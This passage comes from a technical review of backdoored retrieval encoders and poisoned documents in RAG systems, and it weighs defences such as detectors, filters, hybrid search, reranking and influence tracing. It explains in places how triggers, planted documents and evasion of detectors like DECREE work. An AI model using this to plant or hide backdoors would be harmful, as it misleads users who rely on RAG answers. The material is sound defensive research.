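The training loss helps explain why the backdoor survives fine-tuning. It depends only on the scores of the queries in the training data, which don't include the triggered question. In the pump maker's system, the clean question at (2, 0.2) therefore has the same loss whether the triggered question is at (1.9, 0.3) or (0.4, 2.2). Fine-tuning may still move the triggered question, since all queries share the same weights, but nothing in the loss favours moving it back. The backdoor survived even though the word "author" presumably occurred in some of the clean training questions, with the correct passages.

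The test may somewhat understate how well fine-tuning on clean data removes the backdoor. The defender's set was the same size as the clean part of the attacker's training data and may have contained the same pairs. If so, the encoder had already learned them, and training on them again would have changed its weights little. Data from a very different field would change the weights more. The test also covered only one trigger word and one retriever.

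### Adding a backdoor in order to remove one

In another defence, BPO, the defender plants a second backdoor in the encoder and then removes it. The defender picks a new trigger, trains the encoder to return wrong documents for queries that contain it, and then trains the encoder to return the right documents for the same queries. If the attacker's backdoor relies on the same weights or internal signals, the second round of training should remove it too.

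BPO was originally a defence for image classifiers. Xu and colleagues adapted it to retrieval in two versions, one that gave each triggered query a different wrong document and one that gave them all the same document. The starting scores match those of the attack that keeps returning the article on Pavia Cathedral, so this test apparently used that backdoor. Every version tested made answers to triggered questions slightly worse. On HotpotQA, F1 on these questions fell from 28.07 to at best 27.54 and 25.99 with the two versions. On TriviaQA, it fell from 48.67 to 47.72 and 47.97.

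In a check of the single-document version on 512 training pairs, the defender's chosen document scored highest for 100% of the triggered queries after the first stage and for 0% after the second. An operator who took the loss of the defender's backdoor as evidence that the attacker's was also gone would have been wrong, because the attacker's remained.

The same idea has worked in language models. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi et al., 2026) tested it on backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the ASR of a random-string trigger from 83.84% to 1.01%, while ordinary fine-tuning on refusals cut it only to 57.58%. For a Shakespearean-style trigger, the ASR fell from 92.93% to 7.07%, compared with 87.88% after ordinary fine-tuning.

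To explain this, Iwahana and colleagues measured how each trigger changes the model's internal activations on average. In the middle and later layers, the changes had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types, such as a string and a style. All these backdoors have to switch the model from refusing to complying, so they may share a mechanism for doing so, which would explain why removing the backdoor for one trigger disables the others. However, the defender must know what the attacker wants, because a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests.

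This requirement may explain why BPO failed on the retriever. A backdoor that sends queries to an article about a cathedral may share little with one that sends them to unrelated documents, or to a single document the defender chose arbitrarily. Against BiasRAG, an operator would have to guess the target concept and train a dummy backdoor towards it, which neither study tried.

### Why detectors for classifiers need changing

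An operator who can't count on removing a backdoor can try to detect one. Many detectors were built for classifiers and rely on a fixed list of labels. For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that, when applied to any input, makes the classifier assign that label. If one label needs a much smaller change than the rest, the classifier probably has a backdoor.

A retriever has no fixed list of labels to test. It outputs a vector and then a ranking of documents. Each document could in theory serve as a label, but testing them all would take too long. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) reports that Neural Cleanse took about five minutes on an image classifier with ten classes, or half a minute per class. At that rate, testing a knowledge base of 21 million passages would take about 20 years. The search could also miss a backdoor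 that targets a region of the embedding space rather than a single document.

Scanning a classifier built on the encoder doesn't reliably detect a backdoor either. Feng and colleagues built three classifiers on an image encoder whose backdoor made triggered images produce embeddings like that of a photograph of the digit one. Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor when its anomaly score exceeds 2. The score was 2.18 for the digit classifier, but 1.23 and 1.49 for classifiers of everyday objects and road signs, which had no class for the attacker's target. The operator would have to guess the target before choosing which classifier to build.

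### How the adapted detectors work

Xu and colleagues adapted seven detectors to retrieval. Each detector scores every question in a collection, and the scores should separate questions that contain the trigger from the rest.

Activation clustering uses only the query embeddings. The operator reduces them to fewer dimensions, divides them into two clusters and treats the smaller cluster as suspicious. A question's score is its distance from the centre of the larger cluster minus its distance from the centre of the smaller one. The method assumes that triggered questions are rare and lie close together.

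Spectral signatures also uses the embeddings. The operator subtracts the average embedding $\bar e$ from each question's embedding $e_i$ and finds the direction $v$ in which the results vary most. The score is

$$a_i=\big((e_i-\bar e)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

Suppose the pump maker's log has 97 ordinary pump questions at (2, 0.2) and three triggered ones at (0.4, 2.2). The direction of greatest variation runs between the two groups. The triggered questions score about 6.2 and the ordinary ones about 0.006, so the backdoor is easy to detect.

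Now suppose the log has 50 pump questions, 47 hose questions at (−2, 0.2) and the same three triggered questions. The largest variation is then between pumps and hoses. The pump questions score about 3.7, the hose questions 4.3 and the triggered questions 0.11. The method still separates the triggered questions, but they have the lowest scores, so an operator who investigated the highest scores would miss them.

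Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. The defender searches for a prefix $u$ that moves queries a long way in the suspect encoder but not in a clean reference encoder. Leaving out a term that keeps the prefix similar to real words, the search maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[D_{\text{suspect}}(q_j,u)-\alpha D_{\text{reference}}(q_j,u)\big],$$

where $D$ is 1 minus the cosine similarity between a query's vectors with and without the prefix, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the reference encoder. In the pump example, the trigger moves the question by 0.72 in the poisoned encoder and 0.002 in the clean one, so it would stand out. The method then gives a high score to any question that contains a word similar to the recovered prefix. It requires the weights of both encoders. Xu and colleagues based their versions of Neural Cleanse and PICCOLO, a detector for language models,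 on this one procedure, so agreement between the two is not independent evidence.

The remaining detectors change the question and measure how the retriever's output changes. Top-k instability inserts neutral words such as "please" and measures how much the returned documents change. The adapted version of RAP makes the same insertions but measures how far the embedding moves. STRIP originally mixed an input with others and checked whether a classifier kept giving the same label. For a retriever, Xu and colleagues joined the first half of each question to the second halves of other questions and measured how varied the returned documents were. If the trigger is in the second half of the question, the mixed versions lose it, which may be one reason STRIP did poorly.

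### How well they found triggered questions

The main test used 1,000 unaltered questions from MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that take several facts to answer. Thirty of the 1,000 contained the word "author". Xu and colleagues measured each detector by its AUROC, the probability that a random triggered question scores higher than a random ordinary one. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance, while 0% and 100% both mean perfect separation. The table gives the average distance from 50%, so the maximum is 50 percentage points.

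| Detector | What the operator needs | Backdoor that hides evidence | Backdoor that returns one document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Query embeddings | 46.5 | 40.4 |
| Top-k instability | Lists of returned documents | 44.6 | 34.0 |
| Activation clustering | Query embeddings | 41.2 | 35.3 |
| PICCOLO, adapted | Both encoders' weights | 40.0 | 26.7 |
| Neural Cleanse, adapted | Both encoders' weights | 38.2 | 25.0 |
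| STRIP, adapted | Lists of returned documents | 20.6 | 22.3 |
| RAP, adapted | Query embeddings | 11.4 | 6.3 |

Several of the separations are large. One of these comes from top-k instability, which doesn't require access to the model, so a customer of a hosted search service could use it. But the measure makes detection look easier than it would be in practice, because it gives full credit to a detector that ranks triggered questions lowest. In a similar test on TriviaQA, activation clustering had an average AUROC of 70.0% and an average distance from chance of 32.5 points. If the AUROC had been at least 50% in every run, the average distance would have been 20.0 points. In some runs, therefore, the method tended to score clean questions higher than triggered ones, and an operator who doesn't know the trigger couldn't tell which runs those were.

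False alarms are another difficulty. A threshold that flags 5% of ordinary questions would flag about 49 of the 970 ordinary MuSiQue questions. Even if the detector also caught all 30 triggered questions, most of the flagged questions would be ordinary.

These scores rank questions but don't show whether the encoder has a backdoor. Any collection of embeddings has a smaller cluster and a direction of greatest variation, even if the encoder is clean. Questions about authors also share a topic, so a clean encoder might group them too. The published detector results don't include a clean retriever for comparison, so they don't show how much of the separation comes from the topic.

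These detectors also require the operator's log to contain triggered questions, which is realistic when the trigger is a word like "author" but not when it is a rare string like "cf". Xu and colleagues show that an attacker who prepares for these detectors can considerably reduce the separation, so a weak signal doesn't mean the encoder is clean.

Results also depend on what the operator scores. Li and colleagues applied spectral signatures to their code retriever's knowledge base to find planted code rather than triggered questions, and the method found none of the planted code. Activation clustering found 55% to 75% of it, depending on the trigger word. They describe these rates as consistently lower than those for two older attacks, but the rate for the word "get" was higher (75%, compared with 61% and 72%). They report no false-alarm rates for these tests, which matter because a detector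 that flagged every document would find 100% of the planted code.

### DECREE, a detector for encoders

Feng and colleagues designed DECREE to check an encoder for backdoors without labels, a downstream classifier or a reference model. It relies on the fact that a BadEncoder-type backdoor maps different images containing the trigger to nearly the same target embedding. Adding the trigger to 1,024 unrelated images raised their average cosine similarity from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored encoder, but only from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean one.

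The defender doesn't know the trigger, so DECREE searches for one:

1. The defender collects a set of ordinary images, which need not come from the encoder's training data.
2. An optimiser adjusts a patch, both its pattern and the area it covers, and adds it to every image.
3. It looks for the smallest patch that gives all the images nearly the same embedding.
4. If that patch covers less than a tenth of the image, DECREE reports a backdoor.

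A clean encoder has no region where the embeddings of unrelated images naturally cluster, so the patch has to cover much more of the image to make them similar than it does with a backdoored encoder. In tests on 444 encoders, DECREE detected 330 of the 333 with backdoors and wrongly flagged 2 of the 111 clean ones. In a speed test, a scan took 15 to 20 seconds. Feng and colleagues also trained an encoder specifically to evade DECREE. It escaped detection, but its attack success rate on one task fell from 99.9% to 69.9%.

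These results classify whole models, which is what an operator choosing a checkpoint needs. But DECREE doesn't handle text triggers, because an optimiser can't adjust words in small steps as it can pixels. Feng and colleagues also found that DECREE may miss triggers spread over the whole image.

Even with a way to search over words, DECREE's assumption would suit some retriever backdoors better than others. The cathedral attack draws all triggered questions towards one document, which should produce the dense region DECREE looks for. The evidence-hiding attack sends different questions to different irrelevant passages, so their embeddings need not be close together. BiasRAG has a common target region, but its trigger is meant to work only on questions about one group. A search over general questions might correctly show that no short string brings their embeddings together.

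*Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a backdoor in vision encoders that becomes active when the encoder is fine-tuned. Its detectors include DECREE, with the same threshold of a tenth. An operator worried about such an attack would need to scan the encoder again after fine-tuning it.

### Replacing the encoder

Replacing a suspect encoder with one from a trusted source avoids having to detect the backdoor. The clean baselines in the attack studies show how much performance this would restore. For example, on HotpotQA questions that naturally contain "author", going back to the original E5 retriever would recover the roughly 35 points of F1 lost to the backdoor.

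The work needed to replace a backdoored encoder depends on which parts the attacker changed. In BiasRAG, the document encoder is clean, so the operator can install the matching original query encoder and keep the index. But the operator loses any specialised training they downloaded the encoder for and may have to repeat it on their own data. With the retrievers of Xu and colleagues or Li and colleagues, the supplied model also produced the document vectors, so the operator must embed the whole knowledge base again.

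Replacing the encoder doesn't remove planted documents, and BiasRAG's documents had a success rate of 59.20% even with a clean encoder. The operator also has to verify that the new file comes from the trusted publisher. Bagwe and colleagues recommend keeping records of where each retriever came from, but they didn't test how much this helps.

### Comparing rankings with a reference encoder

An operator who wants to keep the specialised encoder can compare it with a trusted one. Comparing their rankings on ordinary questions would miss a rare trigger, and honest fine-tuning changes rankings too. A better comparison would measure how each encoder reacts to an added string. For a candidate string $\tau$ and test questions $q_1,\dots,q_n$, the operator could calculate

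$$C(\tau)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[O_{\text{reference}}(q_j,\tau)-O_{\text{suspect}}(q_j,\tau)\big],$$

where $O$ is the share of a question's top k documents that remain after adding the string. A harmless string should have a value near 0, since it affects both encoders about equally. In the pump example with k = 1, the trigger leaves the manual in first place with the clean encoder and replaces it with the poisoned one, so the value for that question is 1. Because the formula compares documents and not vectors, the two encoders don't need to share a vector space, although each needs an index that matches it.

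None of the studies above tested this check. The closest method is Xu and colleagues' trigger inversion, which also uses a clean reference encoder but compares embeddings. Its moderate results suggest that a reference encoder is useful but not decisive.

The computation seems manageable for short triggers. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so adding each one to 200 questions and running both encoders would produce 12 million embeddings. Computing them would take about five hours on eight GPUs at the speed Karpukhin and colleagues reached with full passages in 2020. The searches would take additional time.

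A joint condition would weaken the signal in this search, as in any search for a suspicious string, so the operator should also look at the largest changes for individual questions and choose questions about many groups and topics. Triggers made of several words would require far more combinations than any operator could try, and a trigger based on a grammatical mistake or a writing style isn't a string the operator could add to a list.

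## Defences at the query, the documents and the answer

An operator can also defend a RAG system without examining the encoder. The joint attack needs a query that contains the trigger, a planted document in the index, a high rank for that document and a language model that repeats its content. Each defence in this section tries to prevent one of these conditions.

Almost all the evidence for these defences comes from tests with planted documents and a clean retriever. Zhang and colleagues assume that attackers can't change the retriever. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), Kumar and Sahaym criticise document filters but exclude changes to the retriever's weights. Bagwe and colleagues did test three simple defences against BiasRAG, an attack that poisons the encoder.

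### BiasRAG's defence test

Bagwe and colleagues report these target-group success rates:

| Defence | Success rate | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.20% | ± 1.20 |
| Query rewriting | 60.80% | ± 5.10 |
| Data filtering | 62.55% | ± 2.33 |
| Perplexity filtering | 57.23% | ± 8.32 |

None of the three defences made much difference. The rate with perplexity filtering was two points lower, but it varied by about eight points between runs. The paper's text gives a rate above 59% with every defence, which doesn't match the 57.23% in the table.

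It is unclear whether this test used the full attack. The rate without a defence, 59.20%, is 31 points below the headline 90.05% and equals the ablation figure for planted documents with a clean encoder. If the researchers left out the poisoned encoder here too, the table shows only that the defences failed against the documents. However, the fine-tuning test also starts at 59.20%, and that test would make little sense without a poisoned encoder, so the match may be a copying error. Either way, the table is weak evidence of how these defences would perform against the poisoned encoder and documents together.

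### The benchmark with a clean retriever

Zhang and colleagues tested seven defences against 13 attacks. The table gives the ASR on Natural Questions for four of the attacks. The "planted instruction" attack explicitly instructs the model to give the false answer.

| Defence | What it does | PoisonedRAG | Planted instruction | CorruptRAG-AK | AgentPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 62% | 94% | 88% | 99% |
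| Paraphrasing | Rewords the query | 62% | 93% | 83% | 48% |
| Perplexity filter | Removes text that a language model finds surprising | 60% | 94% | 89% | 100% |
| InstructRAG | Makes the model explain how the documents support its answer | 57% | 41% | 62% | 4% |
| AstuteRAG | Makes the model weigh the documents against its own knowledge | 58% | 42% | 69% | 8% |
| RobustRAG | Answers from each document separately and combines the results | 31% | 28% | 26% | 49% |
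| TrustRAG | Removes suspicious clusters of documents, then compares the rest with the model's own knowledge | 5% | 3% | 4% | 2% |

The seventh defence, a filter on the length of document vectors, did no better than the perplexity filter. TrustRAG was clearly the best, although even with it the system answered only 67% to 72% of the attacked questions correctly. InstructRAG and AstuteRAG worked well against AgentPoison, whose goal in this test is to make the model refuse to answer, but much less well against attacks meant to produce false answers.

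### Rewriting the query

Query rewriting tries to remove the trigger by having a language model reword the query before it reaches the encoder, which requires one extra model call. If the pump maker's system turns "How do I start the pump cf" into "How do I switch on the pump?", the trigger "cf" is gone and BiasRAG's encoder should treat the question as clean. Rewriting would probably also correct the grammatical mistakes that activate the attack of Long and colleagues. But a trigger that is part of the question's meaning, such as the word "author", would often remain.

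The benchmark results fit this explanation. Paraphrasing roughly halved AgentPoison's success rate, probably because it changed the optimised trigger string, and had no effect on PoisonedRAG, which has no trigger. The benefit against AgentPoison may be larger than the table suggests. Phantom had not worked in the tested setting, yet paraphrasing raised the refusal rate under it from 0% to 30%, so some refusals may come from the rewording itself.

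The rewritten query has to replace the original, because the trigger would still reach the encoder in a system that sends both, such as the search agent that Xu and colleagues attacked.

Bagwe and colleagues also recommend rewriting mentions of protected attributes, but they did not test this defence. Replacing the name of a group with a neutral term would keep the other half of BiasRAG's activating condition from being met, but users who wanted information about that group would get less relevant documents.

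### Checking documents before indexing

Checks at ingestion are meant to keep planted documents out of the index, and they run once per document instead of once per query. The most basic check uses provenance, a record of where each document came from and who submitted it. With this record, an operator can accept only approved sources, give more weight to reliable ones, and delete everything from a source that later turns out to be malicious. Bagwe and colleagues also recommend scoring documents by trust, but again they don't test the recommendation.

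Tran and colleagues describe several such systems. RAGRank adds a measure of the source's authority to the retrieval score, SeCon-RAG filters the database by meaning and by clusters of similar text, and another method strips hidden instructions from web pages.

Adding an authority bonus to the score may not be enough against a poisoned encoder. In the pump example, the planted notice scores 2.24 for the triggered question and the manual 0.4, so the manual would need a bonus of more than 1.84 to rank first. With the clean encoder, the manual already leads by 1.9 to 0.49 and needs no bonus. An operator who chose the bonus by testing ordinary questions would probably set it too low. Excluding unapproved sources avoids this problem, because an excluded document can't rank.

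Source checks work only if the operator can identify the source. Kumar and Sahaym assume a reliable identity system when they use a source's record to adjust their filter, and they do not cover false but fluent documents from legitimate sources. An attacker could produce such documents by editing a Wikipedia page or using a real customer's account.

### Filtering what the retriever returns

A perplexity filter can catch the unnatural strings that some optimised attacks produce. It is poorly suited to detecting BiasRAG, whose second phase selects fluent text, or any attack that uses a language model to write its documents. Kumar and Sahaym found that a perplexity filter missed all of PoisonedRAG's original passages for Natural Questions, but only 6.2% of the passages they generated from the attack's template for a medical collection. The result therefore depends heavily on how the poisoned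 text is produced.

Some filters may mainly detect the copy of the user's question that researchers put in their test passages. PoisonedRAG starts each planted passage with the question, and at least 8 of the 21 published defence evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed used passages containing it. Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from the original passages and tested RAGuard, a filter that compares the perplexity of a document's two halves and checks the document's similarity to the query. The retriever still returned 93% of the shortened passages for their questions, and the share that RAGuard missed rose from 19.1% to 76.3%.

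Poisoned documents are harder to filter out after an attack on the encoder, because the attacker no longer needs to copy the question into them, and a copied question is one of the best signs of poisoning.

A filter also needs a threshold above which it removes a document, and a threshold that works on one kind of poison can fail on another. Kumar and Sahaym tested their own filter on poisoned medical documents that matched genuine ones in length. Its AUROC was still 95.3%, but at its fixed threshold it missed 98.6% of the poisoned documents. With a new threshold that removed 5% of the clean documents, it would have missed 32.1%. An operator can set such a threshold from the scores of clean documents alone. Of the 21 evaluations, 12 don't report how many clean documents the defence removed at the threshold they used.

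In tests on a desktop computer without a GPU, the slowest method was ReliabilityRAG's, which uses a separate model to look for contradictions between the retrieved documents. RAGDefender groups similar documents and removes those closest to each other.

| Filter | Time per query | Clean documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| RAGDefender | 0.02 seconds | 5.7% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0.13 seconds | 24.4% |
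| RAGuard | 0.49 seconds | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 0.50 seconds | 0.3% |
| ReliabilityRAG's contradiction check | 7.26 seconds | 42.0% |

### Adding keyword search

Hybrid retrieval combines a dense ranking with a keyword ranking such as BM25. One common method, reciprocal rank fusion, gives document $d$ the score

$$\frac{1}{c+r_{\text{dense}}(d)}+\frac{1}{c+r_{\text{keyword}}(d)},$$

where $r$ is the document's rank in each list and $c$ is a constant, often 60. The keyword ranking uses no embeddings, so a poisoned encoder can't change it.

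For the triggered pump question, the poisoned encoder ranks the planted notice first and the manual second. A keyword search would probably reverse that order, because the manual contains both "start" and "pump". Each document then scores 1/61 + 1/62, or about 0.033, so they tie, and with k = 2 the language model receives both. Hybrid retrieval therefore keeps the correct document in the results but doesn't necessarily exclude the planted one. In a larger collection, a notice that shared few words with the question would rank much lower in the keyword list and might drop out of the combined results.

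*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that simple hybrid retrieval, which combines BM25 keyword search with vector search, blocked every attack in its experiments that used two planted documents and optimised text with the retriever's gradients. This optimisation targets only the vector ranking, so the text may not rank well on keywords. Hybrid retrieval would probably do less against PoisonedRAG, whose passages contain all the words of the question.

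Keyword search alone is not a good substitute. In *RAGuard*, a different defence from the filter of the same name, Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) found that false rewrites of genuine passages had an ASR of 0% to 1.1% with BM25. They attribute the low ASR to the rewrites keeping most of the original keywords, and don't count it as a successful defence. With 10% of the samples poisoned, BM25 also placed the correct passage in the top five for only 7.0% of queries, compared with 25.9% for a dense retriever.

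### Reranking with an independent model

A reranker reorders the documents the retriever returns. The usual kind, a cross-encoder, reads the query and each document together, so it doesn't use the poisoned encoder's vectors.

*SilentRetrieval* (2026) tested reranking against documents that an attacker had optimised to keep a natural meaning. The share of queries with a poisoned passage in the top ten fell from 84.6% to 73.2% with a small reranker and to 68.4% with the best of the larger ones. Combining the small reranker with hybrid retrieval reduced the share to 67.3%, and the attack then succeeded in 41.5% of answers. Reranking adds an estimated 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per query.

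A reranker can only choose from the candidates it receives. If the retriever supplies 50 documents and the poisoned encoder has ranked the manual 80th, the reranker never receives it. Adding the top keyword search results to the candidates would help, since the keyword search would probably find the manual.

An independent reranker should be most useful when the retriever returns an irrelevant document, such as the article on Pavia Cathedral that one attack made it return for unrelated questions. BiasRAG's planted documents are harder to reject because they concern the same group as the query. None of the studies above tested reranking with a poisoned encoder.

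Some defences depend on the encoder that the operator should distrust. *ProGRank* (2026) computes its new ranking from the deployed retriever, or from a surrogate if that is unavailable. An operator who suspects the encoder would do better to use a surrogate from a trusted source.

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) describes RAGPart, which splits each document into fragments and embeds them separately. This could expose a document that scores high because it contains a copied question, since its other fragments would score lower. But if every sentence of a planted paragraph expresses the target concept, all its fragments will lie near the vector of the triggered query.

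### Answering from each document separately

RobustRAG limits the influence of any one document by having the model answer from each document separately and combining the answers. In the simplest version, the most common answer is chosen. If one of five documents is false, the other four can outvote it, but three false documents that agree would outvote the remaining two. The method needs a model call for each document and is less suitable for questions whose answer combines facts from several documents.

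In the benchmark, RobustRAG cut the success rate of the three attacks with false answers to 26–31%, but accuracy was only 39–46%. PoisonedRAG's texts filled about 4.8 of the five places, so a plain vote should have failed almost every time. Some of the correct answers may have come from what the model learned in training.

A compromised retriever can leave genuine documents in the minority. On Natural Questions, for example, CAREAttack filled almost all of the top five results with the attacker's passages, which would leave the genuine documents hardly any votes. RobustRAG's guarantee covers only a limited number of malicious documents, and a poisoned encoder makes that limit easier to exceed.

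ReliabilityRAG has the same weakness. It searches for the largest set of documents that don't contradict each other. If the retriever returns four false notices about the pump and one genuine manual, the largest consistent set is the four notices.

*Divide and Doubt* (2026) tested eight defences when the attacker planted five documents for each question and the system retrieved five, so the planted documents could fill the whole list. The results for one attack, Paradox, on Natural Questions included:

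| Defence | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 34% |
| RobustRAG | 20% |
| AstuteRAG | 7% |
| TrustRAG | 5% |
| SeCon-RAG | 4% |

ReliabilityRAG, which depends on a consistent majority, barely helped. AstuteRAG and TrustRAG also use what the model learned in training, which the attacker didn't plant. That works for questions about well-known facts, but the pump maker's manual probably wasn't in the training data, so the model couldn't identify which of two sets of instructions is correct.

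These tests used clean retrievers. In a separate test of its own attack, *Divide and Doubt* found that Contriever returned 85.9% of the planted passages and DPR 42.6%. Poisoning the encoder may therefore help an attacker more with DPR, the retriever BiasRAG attacks, than with Contriever.

Voting might work better against BiasRAG if only one planted document reaches the top five and the other four are neutral. But the altered encoder can also lead the system to retrieve biased text that was already in the collection. And when the task is to continue a prompt, there is no single correct answer to vote for.

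### Measuring each document's influence

The second RAGuard has two layers. The first trains the retriever to rank false rewrites below the original passages. The second, called ZKIP, removes each retrieved document in turn and measures how the answer changes. Let $y$ be the answer with all the documents, $y_{-i}$ the answer without document $i$, and $H$ and $H_{-i}$ the model's uncertainty in each case. In simplified notation, the document's score is

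$$A_i=1-\mathrm{sim}(y,y_{-i})+\lambda\max(0,\,H-H_{-i}),$$

where sim is the cosine similarity of the two answers' embeddings and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second part. A document scores high if the answer changes a lot without it, or if the model becomes more certain. The system discards the document with the highest score.

Suppose the pump maker's system retrieves the manual and one false notice and answers that the pump is unsafe. Removing the notice changes the answer to the starting instructions, so the notice gets a high score, while the manual scores near zero because removing it leaves the answer the same. If the system retrieves two false notices, removing either one leaves the other in place, so neither gets a high score. Kumar and colleagues describe such agreeing documents as the method's central weakness.

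On Natural Questions with 10% of the samples poisoned, the attack success rate (ASR) was 10.1% with an ordinary retriever, 7.2% with the specially trained one and 0% with ZKIP on either. Training alone was unreliable, since it raised the ASR from 6.1% to 9.1% at 5% poisoning. ZKIP needs six model calls per query when k = 5. It can also remove a genuine document that contains the only correct answer, because that document strongly influences the answer.

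The 0% result comes from an easy test, because the attack rarely succeeded even without a defence. Each setting had 33 to 190 questions open to attack, and the researchers ran each setting once. Kumar and colleagues had not yet tested PoisonedRAG, and they exclude backdoor triggers.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look for influential words instead of influential documents. Their detector, TRACE, measures the influence of a token with embedding $x_i$ as

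$$I(x_i)=\big\lVert\nabla_{x_i}\log P(y\mid x)\big\rVert,$$

where $x$ is the whole input and $y$ is a fixed phrase, "Yes, the answer is:". The value is large if a small change to the token's embedding would strongly change the probability that the model produces the phrase. TRACE then works in two steps:

1. It finds the most influential tokens in each retrieved document and keeps the phrases that recur in several documents.
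2. It puts each of these phrases in the place of $y$ and repeats the calculation. If influential tokens again recur across documents, it raises an alert.

With balanced settings, TRACE detected 88.1% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13.2% of clean queries. It also often recovers the attacker's intended answer. With Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a check took 1.2 seconds, compared with 9.0 for RAGForensics, an older method that uses a language model to judge the documents. TRACE needs the language model's gradients, so operators can't use it with a model they reach only through an ordinary commercial API.

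In practice, most of TRACE's alarms would be false. If attackers target 10 of the pump maker's 10,000 monthly questions, TRACE would catch about nine and raise about 1,300 false alarms. It also tends to flag good evidence. In 17 cases where at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, the false-alarm rate was 39.2%. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE as a screening step before a closer check.

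The tests of this defence used PoisonedRAG, with five planted documents per question and a clean Contriever. The defence doesn't cover attacks that plant a single document. It might also miss BiasRAG, because a bias that each document expresses in different words doesn't necessarily produce a recurring phrase.

### Tracing a bad answer back to its document

Tracing starts after someone notices a bad answer. Tran and colleagues describe two systems, RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, that identify the responsible documents from evidence such as their rank, their relevance to the query and the effect of removing them. The operator can then delete those documents and use provenance records to find others from the same source. When Chen and colleagues ran RAGForensics with three language models, it detected 84.7% to 99.0% of PoisonedRAG's attacks, depending on the model and dataset.

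Defenders have to notice an attack before they can respond to it, and they may never notice it if only the attacker enters the trigger. Bagwe and colleagues suggest scanning finished answers for unfairness. Unlike a test before deployment, such a scan would cover the rare queries that contain the trigger. It would need a better measure of bias than a word list to avoid flagging many harmless answers.

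Deleting the document doesn't repair the encoder. To check whether the encoder is also at fault, an operator could use a trusted encoder to score the document against the logged query. In the pump example, the planted notice ranks above the manual with the poisoned encoder and below it with the clean one. A reversal like this suggests that the encoder is at fault. The log must contain the query exactly as the encoder received it, since a cleaned-up copy might no longer contain the trigger.

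### When the documents are genuine

Checks on documents alone can't stop the attacks of Xu and colleagues, which misuse documents that the victim already has. A provenance or perplexity check gives a document the same result for every query. The article on Pavia Cathedral is fluent, accurate and from a trusted source, so it should pass. A rule strict enough to block it would also block it for people who ask about the cathedral. The fault is in the match between the query and the document, so only a check that examines both can detect it.

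Filters are even less useful when the attack hides evidence, because they can remove documents but can't restore a missing one. Tracing is similarly limited, because the bad answer results from the system's failure to retrieve a document. Keyword search could retrieve the missing document if it shares enough words with the question.

Retrieving less often also reduces the attacker's opportunities. Zhang and colleagues found that FLARE, a system that skips retrieval when the model doesn't need it, was much more resistant to planted documents. It should also be more resistant to a poisoned encoder, which has no effect when the model answers without searching. But skipping retrieval protects only the questions the model can answer from its training, and operators usually add retrieval for the others.
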